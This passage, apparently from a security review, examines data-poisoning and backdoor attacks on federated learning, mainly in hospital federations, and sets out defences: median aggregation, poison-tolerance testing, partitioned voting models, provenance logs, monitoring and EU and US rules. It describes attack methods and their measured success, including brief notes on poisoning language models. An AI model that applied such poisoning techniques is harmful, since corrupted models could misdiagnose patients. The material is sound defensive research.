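If the server picks 10 of 100 phones at random, a given phone has a 10% chance of taking part in a round. The chance that it takes part in five particular rounds in a row is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. Chen and colleagues use this figure to argue that an attack lasting several rounds is almost impossible. Many earlier papers let the attacker take part whenever the attack required it.

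The figure is correct for consecutive rounds, but the phone will return many times during training. The table compares this phone with one in the FEMNIST simulation and with a hospital whose federation uses every member in every round.

| Client | Chance of taking part in a given round | Expected rounds out of 500 | Chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phone among 100, with 10 chosen | 10% | 50 | 0.001% |
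| One phone among 34,000, with 50 chosen | 0.15% | 0.7 | Practically zero |
| One hospital, with all chosen | 100% | 500 | 100% |

If each round uses ten of 100 phones, chosen at random, a given phone has a 41% chance of taking part at least once in any five rounds. An attacker who controls 10 of the phones will have at least one in about 67% of rounds. To be 99% sure of getting at least four of the ten places in a round, the attacker would need to control about 70 phones.

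Random selection doesn't reduce a client's average influence. If the server picks 10 of 100 phones each round and all phones have equal amounts of data, each phone supplies a tenth of the average in about a tenth of the rounds. That comes to 1% overall, the same as if the server used all 100 phones every round. Random selection does concentrate the attacker's influence in fewer rounds, and honest clients can undo some of the damage between them.

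Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, analyse this effect. In their model, trainers take turns one at a time, which is simpler than ordinary federated learning. Suppose the attacker gets each turn with probability $p$ and needs $\tau$ turns to plant a backdoor. The expected number of turns depends on what honest training does to an unfinished backdoor:

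$$T_{\text{kept}} = \frac{\tau}{p}, \qquad T_{\text{erased}} = \frac{1-p^{\tau}}{(1-p)\,p^{\tau}}$$

The first formula applies if honest turns don't undo the attacker's progress, and the second if a single honest turn erases it, so that the attacker needs $\tau$ turns in a row. With $p = 0.1$ and $\tau = 5$, the attack takes about 50 turns in total in the first case and about 111,000 in the second. Real training probably falls between the two, and an attack on rare inputs will be closer to the first case.

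The analysis assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who poisons the last few rounds leaves honest clients no time to repair the model. A phone would be chosen for those rounds only by chance, but a hospital that takes part in every round will be in the last one, and it may know the number of rounds in advance.

### Experiments with medical data

The clearest demonstration of the harm one hospital can do comes from radiotherapy. Planners need a CT scan to calculate the radiation dose, and some models can produce an artificial one from an MRI scan, which spares the patient an extra examination. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on brain scans from 79 patients at four centres, all of which took part in each of the 20 training rounds. A fifth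 centre, with 23 patients, was used only for testing.

The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into its MRI and CT images, at levels of 10%, 50% and 100%. At 100%, noise replaced the images completely. The table shows the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT scale for how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays.

| Poisoned centre | Share of the 79 patients | Averaging, 100% noise | Median, 100% noise | Averaging, 10% noise | Median, 10% noise |
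|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 192 | 115 | 111 | 111 |
| B | 18% | 223 | 111 | 104 | 108 |
| C | 27% | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |
| D | 37% | 787 | 131 | 121 | 109 |

Without poisoning, the error was 107 HU with averaging and 109 HU with the median. Under plain averaging, a centre that trained on pure noise made the model unusable for everyone. The two largest centres did by far the most harm, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to their having more data. The amount of data can't be the full explanation, because centre B had one fewer patient than centre A but did slightly more harm.

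The coordinate-wise median prevented most of the damage. When D trained on pure noise, the error at centre C was still about 127 HU, compared with 98 HU without poisoning. The median did little harm when nobody was attacking, unlike in the lung clinic example. The four centres used different scanners, but all scanned brains for the same purpose, so no centre depended on a pattern that was rare at the others.

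The 10% noise was harder to deal with. When B was poisoned, the error under averaging was slightly lower than without an attack. When D was poisoned, it rose by about 13 HU, roughly as much as errors normally vary between patients. The researchers suspect that a server can't reliably distinguish such weak noise from ordinary differences between scanners. They did not calculate radiation doses, but they warn that routine quality checks mainly catch obvious anatomical faults, so a small but consistent error in the CT values could go unnoticed and affect the calculated dose.

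Hospitals might not want to rely on the median, because it requires the server to see individual updates. In the same study, a curious server with that access could tell scans used in training from other scans almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Secure aggregation reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues call secure aggregation and the median complementary, but they tested them separately, and the four centres couldn't simply switch on both, because secure aggregation hides the updates the median needs.

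In *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification*, Kumar, Mohan and colleagues (2025) looked for an attack that would do a lot of damage with small changes. They distorted the regions of medical images that matter most to the model and adjusted the strength of the attack to avoid detection. They tested it on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, microscope images of tissue (Camelyon17) and photographs of skin lesions (HAM10000). They report that a distortion budget of 24% reduced test accuracy by 44.49%, and that their attack was less visible than others. Any hospital that tested the finished model on images it trusted would still easily notice a loss of that size.

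Backdoors can leave accuracy on ordinary medical images largely intact. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (2024) reports an attack success rate above 99% on ISIC-2019, another collection of skin images, whether clients had similar or uneven data. Accuracy on clean images was above 70% both with and without the attack, though it could still have dropped by several points.

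Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, studied models that link images with text. Most of their tests concern evasion, but in one set they planted a backdoor during federated training with five clients. They used small MedMNIST images of organs on CT scans, bowel tissue and kidney cells, and gave each client mostly one class. The table shows results for the weakest version of the attack under plain averaging and under FedProx, a variant that keeps each client's model close to the shared one.

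| Images | Method | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Averaging | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Bowel tissue | Averaging | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Kidney cells | Averaging | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100.0% |
| Organs | FedProx | 76.1% | 61.3% | 50.2% |
| Bowel tissue | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.8% |

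The high success rates for plain averaging are not evidence of a hidden backdoor. The bowel tissue model's accuracy fell from 85% to 19%, a drop any hospital would notice. Its results were also identical for the weak, medium and strong attacks. It may have given nearly every image the attacker's chosen label.

The FedProx results are better evidence. On bowel tissue, clean accuracy didn't fall, and the model gave the attacker's answer for about half of the triggered images. On kidney cells, it did so for nearly all of them. But the kidney-cell model was right less than half the time even before the attack, and Fime and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model would give the attacker's answer. They also don't say how many of the five clients were poisoned.

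### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the federation the attacker controls:

| Study | Clients | Malicious clients | Clients used in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 25 or 50, at random |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 1% to 10% | 10, at random |
| Fime and colleagues | 5 | At least 20% | All |
| Raggio and colleagues | 4 | 25% | All |

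One hospital in a federation of four makes up 25% of the clients, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss as absurd for phones. They are right that nobody is likely to take over 250 million phones, but an attacker in a small federation needs only one hospital. Their argument about contracts concerns how likely such an attack is, so it is compatible with the radiotherapy experiment, which measures how much damage the attack would do.

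Each hospital's share of the data matters as well as the number of hospitals. Centre D had 37% of the patients in the radiotherapy experiment. The largest of the 20 hospitals in EXAM had about 19%, and a typical hospital among the 49 that trained the FeTS model had about 2%. Site 48, whose faulty tumour outlines did no visible harm to the FeTS model, had less than 1%. The Cancer AI Alliance, with four centres, is closer to the radiotherapy experiment than to EXAM or FeTS, although it has far more patients than the experiment did.

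The harm also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy for everyone has to outweigh honest data on common cases, which is difficult with a small share of the clients. A backdoor or an attack on a rare group has much less honest data to outweigh. In these experiments, norm bounding and the median did well mostly against attacks on general performance, and pure noise is about the easiest kind of poison for them to suppress.

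None of these medical experiments tested data poisoning targeted at one group of patients, which may be the more realistic threat from an insider. They therefore can't show how much of a hospital's data an insider would have to change to make a federated model err on that group.

Few of the experiments used data that reflects a real federation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most popular datasets were not made for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them among imaginary clients. How they divide the data affects how similar the honest updates are, and therefore how easily an attacker can hide. Results on simple datasets can also be misleading. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a few clients with mislabelled data do a lot of damage, and methods that work well there may fail on harder images.

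The radiotherapy experiment used more realistic data, since the scans came from different centres and scanners, but it was a simulation with few patients. Abtahi and colleagues say that all the attack success rates in their review come from laboratory studies. A hospital federation could get a more relevant estimate of the harm by training a model on a poisoned copy of its own data and measuring the model's errors, without releasing it.

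A federation of Mastodon servers training a content moderation model would combine the weaknesses of phones and hospitals. If 20 servers jointly trained a toxicity classifier and all took part in every round, an attacker who set up five of them would control 25% of the clients, the same share as in the radiotherapy experiment. The attacker would not have to get past professional security staff and might not be breaking any contract.

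## How contributions can be limited, tested and traced

An attacker with five Mastodon servers can join a federation only if the federation accepts newcomers without checking them. If it required a year of public moderation history, the attacker would first have to run five believable servers for a year. Hospitals can check a new member more easily, because they know one another and can sign contracts. For members already inside, Casaletto and colleagues recommend encryption keys, multifactor authentication and a private network that blocks outside traffic. These measures keep out strangers, including most who have stolen a password, but not a member's own analyst. Strict admission rules also keep out some honest newcomers, perhaps a new server for speakers of a minority language.

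### Capping each contributor's share

Casaletto and colleagues also advise limiting how much any single member contributes. A platform can train on only the first ten reports from each account, and a federation's server can limit a hospital's weight in the average. These limits take almost no effort to enforce.

A cap on each hospital's influence can't be lower than an equal share, which is 25% in a federation of four hospitals and 2% in one of 50. A cap also makes the model learn less from the largest hospitals. In EXAM, three of the 20 sites held more than half of the cases, and a cap of 10% per site would have cut their combined influence to 30%.

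On a platform, a cap applies to each account, but one person can open many accounts. If each account may supply ten reports, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to submit 10,000 false reports. Getting an account past the text-message check costs about $0.10, so 1,000 accounts cost about $100. A cap therefore works better with a minimum account age, because the attacker can't buy older accounts as cheaply.

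A cap also has to be lower than the number of poisoned examples an attack requires. A hospital allowed to supply 20,000 X-rays can easily include 250 altered ones. To choose a useful cap, the trainer needs to know roughly how many poisoned examples would affect the model.

### Measuring how much poison a training setup tolerates

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed Mithridates to measure this. The engineers poison their own model in a controlled test:

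1. They add an artificial pattern that covers 5% of the picture to a few training images, and give those images a label of their choice.
2. They train the model and test how often it gives that label to new images with the pattern.
3. They repeat this with more poisoned images, from 0.001% to 1% of the data.
4. They note the poisoned share at which the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

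This share is the "resistance point". The result is a cautious estimate because the pattern is deliberately easy to learn. Real attackers would usually want a smaller trigger, which takes more poisoned examples.

The engineers can then search for training settings that raise the resistance point, such as a different learning rate or random noise in the labels. The table shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. The numbers of images are calculated from the percentages that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report.

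| Accuracy on clean images | Poison needed for the large pattern | Poison needed for a one-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.19% (95 images) |
| 87.2% | 0.015% (about 8) | 0.58% (290) |
| 74.5% | 0.056% (28) | 1.78% (890) |
| 46.9% | 0.624% (312) | 9.41% (about 4,700) |

Tripling the resistance to the one-pixel trigger lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Raising resistance ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, which few hospitals would accept. In a simulated federation of 100 clients, better settings raised the share of clients an attacker needed from 4% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%.

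Any team that can retrain its model can use Mithridates, because it changes only the training settings. The measurement took 27 training runs, and the search for better settings took 459 more. The new settings can lower accuracy on rare cases, as they did for cats when the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training data. A model that learns less from a handful of unusual examples will resist backdoors better, but it may also learn less about a rare disease.

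The test covers only triggers, so it doesn't measure how well a model withstands poisoning aimed at one group of patients. The result may also not apply to a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to poison a language model stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. If that is true here, the share of the data that must be poisoned shrinks as the dataset grows. A hospital that doubles its data should therefore repeat the test.

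### Training separate models that vote

A trainer can also limit each contributor's influence without knowing how much poisoned data it would take to corrupt the model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each group and take a majority vote on every new input. Their program uses a number calculated from each image's pixels to assign the image to a group. A poisoned image added to the data enters only one group, so it can change only one vote.

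This is little help against a contributor with many images. If a program spread a million X-rays over 25 groups at random, an insider's 250 altered images would almost certainly reach all 25. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead groups clients by a number calculated from each client's user ID. A client stays in the same group even if it alters its data or updates, so it can change at most one vote.

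Suppose 50 hospitals form 25 groups of two, and each pair trains its own model. For a new X-ray, 18 models vote "pneumonia" and seven vote "normal", a margin of 11. A dishonest hospital can at worst turn one vote for pneumonia into a vote for normal, which reduces the margin by two. With five dishonest hospitals in five different groups, the vote is 13 to 12 and the answer is still pneumonia. With six, it is 12 to 13 and the answer changes. In general, the number of bad contributors that a vote can withstand is

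$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. The value of $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

| Vote of the 25 models | Margin | Dishonest hospitals the answer withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 0 | 25 | 12 |
| 18 to 7 | 11 | 5 |
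| 14 to 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 13 to 12 | 1 | 0 |

A doctor who uses the models sees only the actual vote, which may already include votes from poisoned models. The calculation also works backwards from that vote. If the actual vote is 18 to 7 for pneumonia and at most five hospitals are dishonest, at least 13 models would have voted for pneumonia without any poisoning.

The guarantee covers every way of altering data or updates. It also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't mislead unpoisoned models. But it means only that dishonest contributors haven't changed the answer, which may still be wrong. The guarantee fails if the hospitals share a poisoned source, such as the ready-made first outlines in FeTS, because one attacker could then change all 25 votes. Fake clients also weaken it, since each one can end up in a different group.

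*Deep Partition Aggregation* deals with images, but its guarantee also applies to linked data, such as a network of users. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the condition that each item's group must not depend on any other item. A federation that ranked its hospitals by size and assigned them to groups in turn would break this rule, because one hospital could overstate its size to move others into different groups and so affect many models.

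### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and the table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another.

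| Dataset | Groups | Training images per group | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

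Digits are so easy to recognize that 20 examples per model are nearly enough. On the photographs, using more groups made the vote less accurate and less secure, because weak models disagree more often and leave smaller margins.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a harder task, with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with 16. A model that only has to tell pneumonia from a healthy lung would probably lose less accuracy. Training took less time because the researchers also used smaller models, but 16 models took about six times as long as one to classify the same pictures.

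Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of groups by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a single model needs for acceptable accuracy. If one model needs 40,000 X-rays, a million X-rays are enough for 25 groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes the still unproven conjecture that no defence can tolerate much more poison than this ratio allows. If it is true, the way to withstand more attackers is to collect more data or use models that learn from fewer examples.

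A trainer gives up far less accuracy if attackers can falsify only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split into separate groups. Levine and Feizi kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with 1,000 groups, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false labels. The method would suit a moderation platform concerned about false labels from its annotators, especially if it grouped the labels by annotator. It wouldn't protect a hospital against a technician who alters images.

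The number of groups the training data is split into matters less if the model trained on each group is itself robust to poisoning. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a few groups with robust models gave stronger guarantees against false labels than a very large number of groups.

A vote among models often withstands more poison than the formula guarantees, because an attacker usually needs several poisoned examples to change one model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 small language models trained on separate parts of a set of human preferences. When 10% of the preferences were manipulated, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on the targeted topic and the randomness of the answers. It succeeded at most 3%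 of the time against the 20 models together.

### Voting in a real federation

Cao and colleagues tested their method with 1,000 simulated clients in 500 groups, each of which trained its own model. With 100 malicious clients, the method guaranteed a correct answer on 81% of handwritten digits when clients had similar data, and on about 74% when they didn't. With ordinary averaging and a single shared model, one malicious client reduced the guaranteed accuracy to zero. Each client works on one model, so its workload need not rise, but whoever uses the result has to store and run all 500.

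The method also avoids part of the conflict between robust aggregation rules and secure aggregation. The vote uses only finished models, so each group can hide its members' updates from the server. Groups of two are too small for this, because each hospital could subtract its own update from the total to get its partner's.

Partitioned training suits large federations whose members see similar cases. Small federations gain little from it. With four cancer centres and one model per centre, even a unanimous vote withstands at most two dishonest centres, and no model learns from more than one centre's patients. The method would also serve the lung clinic from the earlier example poorly. If only that clinic often sees a rare disease, at most one model learns to recognise it, and the other 24 outvote it.

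### Recording who changed what

Voting limits the effect of a false diagnosis but doesn't show who entered it. A hospital can trace the diagnosis only if it keeps a record, called provenance, of where each image and label came from and who changed them.

Such a record could begin when a radiologist signs a report. The hospital's software calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and the report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel or word. It stores the code with the time and the radiologist's digital signature. When an analyst exports the image, removes the patient's name and turns the report into a label, the software adds a signed entry for each step. If an analyst relabels pneumonia as "normal", a program can compare the label with the signed report and find the mismatch without a radiologist rereading the X-ray.

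A signature proves who made a diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is right. A dishonest radiologist can sign a false report, and a patient recruited by an attacker can invent a history that becomes a genuine, signed record. Provenance is therefore most useful against tampering by analysts and others who handle the data after the diagnosis. Old records are a problem because, as Abtahi and colleagues note, hospital archives often lack provenance. A hospital that builds its own model also needs provenance records for the parts it didn't make, such as a pretrained model from another company.

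A federation could keep these entries on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite. Alruwaili and Moulahi propose one for model updates, but they acknowledge that earlier blockchain systems often needed a lot of communication and storage, and mostly recorded updates without resisting poisoned ones. Hospitals that trust their coordinator could probably use an ordinary signed log for less money.

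Provenance also helps after an attack. If a hospital finds ten false labels and the same account exported all of them, it can check everything else from that account.

### Finding the site behind an error

If investigators can't explain an error from the signed records, they can still retrain without one site at a time, which takes much less computation with separate voting models than with a single shared model. Suppose the 25 models from the earlier example vote on X-rays of young tuberculosis patients, and one model misses the disease in most of them. The investigators would then suspect the two hospitals that trained it. They can compare the two by retraining only that small model, once without each hospital's data. They still have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as both hospitals having hardly any young patients.

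### Tests on data that each site trusts

Investigators can look for the source of an error only after somebody has noticed it, so each hospital can keep a set of test cases that nobody involved in training can change, preferably with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Before accepting a new version of the shared model, the hospital runs it on these cases and counts the errors separately by age, sex, disease and scanner.

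The hospitals learn more if they combine their counts. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has four young tuberculosis patients in its test set, and a sound model misses 10% of such cases. Each hospital would then have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one miss, so a single miss is weak evidence of a problem. Together the hospitals have 200 such patients and would expect about 20 misses. If they count 40, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

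The hospitals don't have to exchange X-rays for this. Casaletto and colleagues point out that privacy rules often allow organisations to share totals that identify nobody. Very small totals can still identify people. In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed access to some genetic data after researchers showed that published summaries could reveal whether a person had taken part in a study. A coordinator might therefore use secure aggregation to add up the error counts.

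Site tests need no change to the training method, but specialists have to label the cases and keep them up to date. Like other tests on clean images, they miss artificial triggers, and they reveal targeted poisoning only in the groups that testers chose to count. A dishonest hospital can also report false counts.

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust, in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and compares the clients' updates with the result. With 100 clean examples of handwritten digits, a single shared model resisted the attacks they tried about as well as the voting method did. In a hospital federation, the server's dataset would have to include examples from specialists such as the lung clinic, or the server might treat their honest updates as suspect.

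### Watching for disagreement between models

Tests before release can miss an attack, so Abtahi and colleagues propose monitoring models in use with a system called MEDLEY. Several models process each case, for example products from different companies and the two previous versions of the current model. The system measures how often their outputs normally differ and alerts staff if disagreement suddenly increases in one group of patients. Staff then investigate whether the cause is an attack, an improved model or a difficult set of cases.

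Staff couldn't investigate every disagreement. If the models disagreed as often as the paper says radiologists do, a hospital with 1,000 X-rays a day would have 30 to 50 disputed cases daily.

Comparing the models helps explain an alarm. If current models from several companies agree but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one company's model differs from all the others, its training data is worth checking. But models that learned from the same poisoned records could agree on the wrong answer, and an attack already under way when monitoring began would be counted as part of the normal rate.

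Abtahi and colleagues describe their MEDLEY designs as unvalidated. They haven't assessed the computing costs, the number of false alarms or the work for clinicians, and two of the four researchers also helped to develop MEDLEY. Running several commercial models for every patient would be expensive. A federation with separate voting models could try a cheaper version, since it already has the models' votes and could check whether the voting margins are shrinking for particular groups.

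### Why few teams run such checks

Many of these measures need no new technology, but developers seldom look for attacks on their models. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored one for attacks afterwards. Their employers rarely asked for this work, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and the machine-learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other. The interviewees were freelancers recruited through an online job platform, and none named health care or content moderation as their field, so hospitals and social networks may test and monitor their models more often.

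Privacy law gives hospitals another reason for caution. A hospital would have to compare visits across many patients to discover several hundred recruited patients with invented histories. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, make such comparisons difficult. HIPAA allows hospitals to use records for their operations or for research under certain conditions, but according to the paper, most hospitals avoid large searches through identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Abtahi and colleagues also say the GDPR requires patients' explicit consent for automated analysis that significantly affects them.

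Yet the same paper concedes that both laws permit data processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests. It describes the remaining difficulties as operational and surmountable. Hospitals would have to write down a monitoring procedure, document why they need it and avoid discriminating against groups of patients.

The concession weakens the claim that privacy law protects attackers. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a program that only flags records for staff to review. The argument about practice is more convincing. Casaletto and colleagues also observe that unclear wording in the GDPR makes compliance hard even for organisations acting in good faith, and may lead them to share less data. But Abtahi and colleagues don't measure how many hospitals have dropped a security check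 for this reason, or how much longer attacks go unnoticed as a result.

Many checks also avoid the privacy problem. Comparing a training label with the signed report uses only one patient's records at a time, and site tests need only totals. Privacy law matters most for the false-patient scenario, which the paper itself rates as low confidence.

The GDPR may encourage members of a federation to check one another. If several organisations jointly decide how to use personal data, a court can hold each of them fully liable for the damage from a data breach, unless that organisation proves it was in no way responsible. However, this liability concerns the misuse of personal data, and a poisoned model can harm patients without any breach.

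### Duties in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, which it calls data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a particular test, and its general requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a technician with legitimate access. Article 10 also requires developers to address the origin of their training data and how they collected it. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act has no specific requirement to test medical devices against attacks, but they cite a European Parliament page from 2023, before the EU adopted the final text.

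The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027 and to a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to August 2028 for devices and December 2027 for the listed uses. Under either timetable, the maker of a pneumonia detector doesn't yet have to comply with Article 15 in December 2026, but whether the maker of triage software does depends on the postponement. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, but it doesn't mention poisoned training data.

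The EU is also setting up the European Health Data Space, which will give researchers access to health records from all 27 member states. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues want these rules to require robust aggregation, tests against attacks and security certificates for vendors.

In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of connected medical devices to monitor and fix security weaknesses and to list their software components. The list doesn't have to cover training data. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that names data poisoning as a threat manufacturers should address, but FDA guidance isn't binding. Abtahi and colleagues, who cite only older FDA documents, criticise the agency for concentrating on gradual losses of accuracy and propose mandatory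 poisoning tests before approval.

Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 doesn't cover a typical toxicity classifier. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, is more relevant. It requires platforms to warn users who frequently submit clearly unfounded reports of illegal content, and then to temporarily ignore their reports. Very large platforms must also assess the risk that people deliberately manipulate their services. Neither duty restricts which data a platform may train on, so false labels from a user's old reports can stay in the training set even after the platform starts ignoring that user's new ones.
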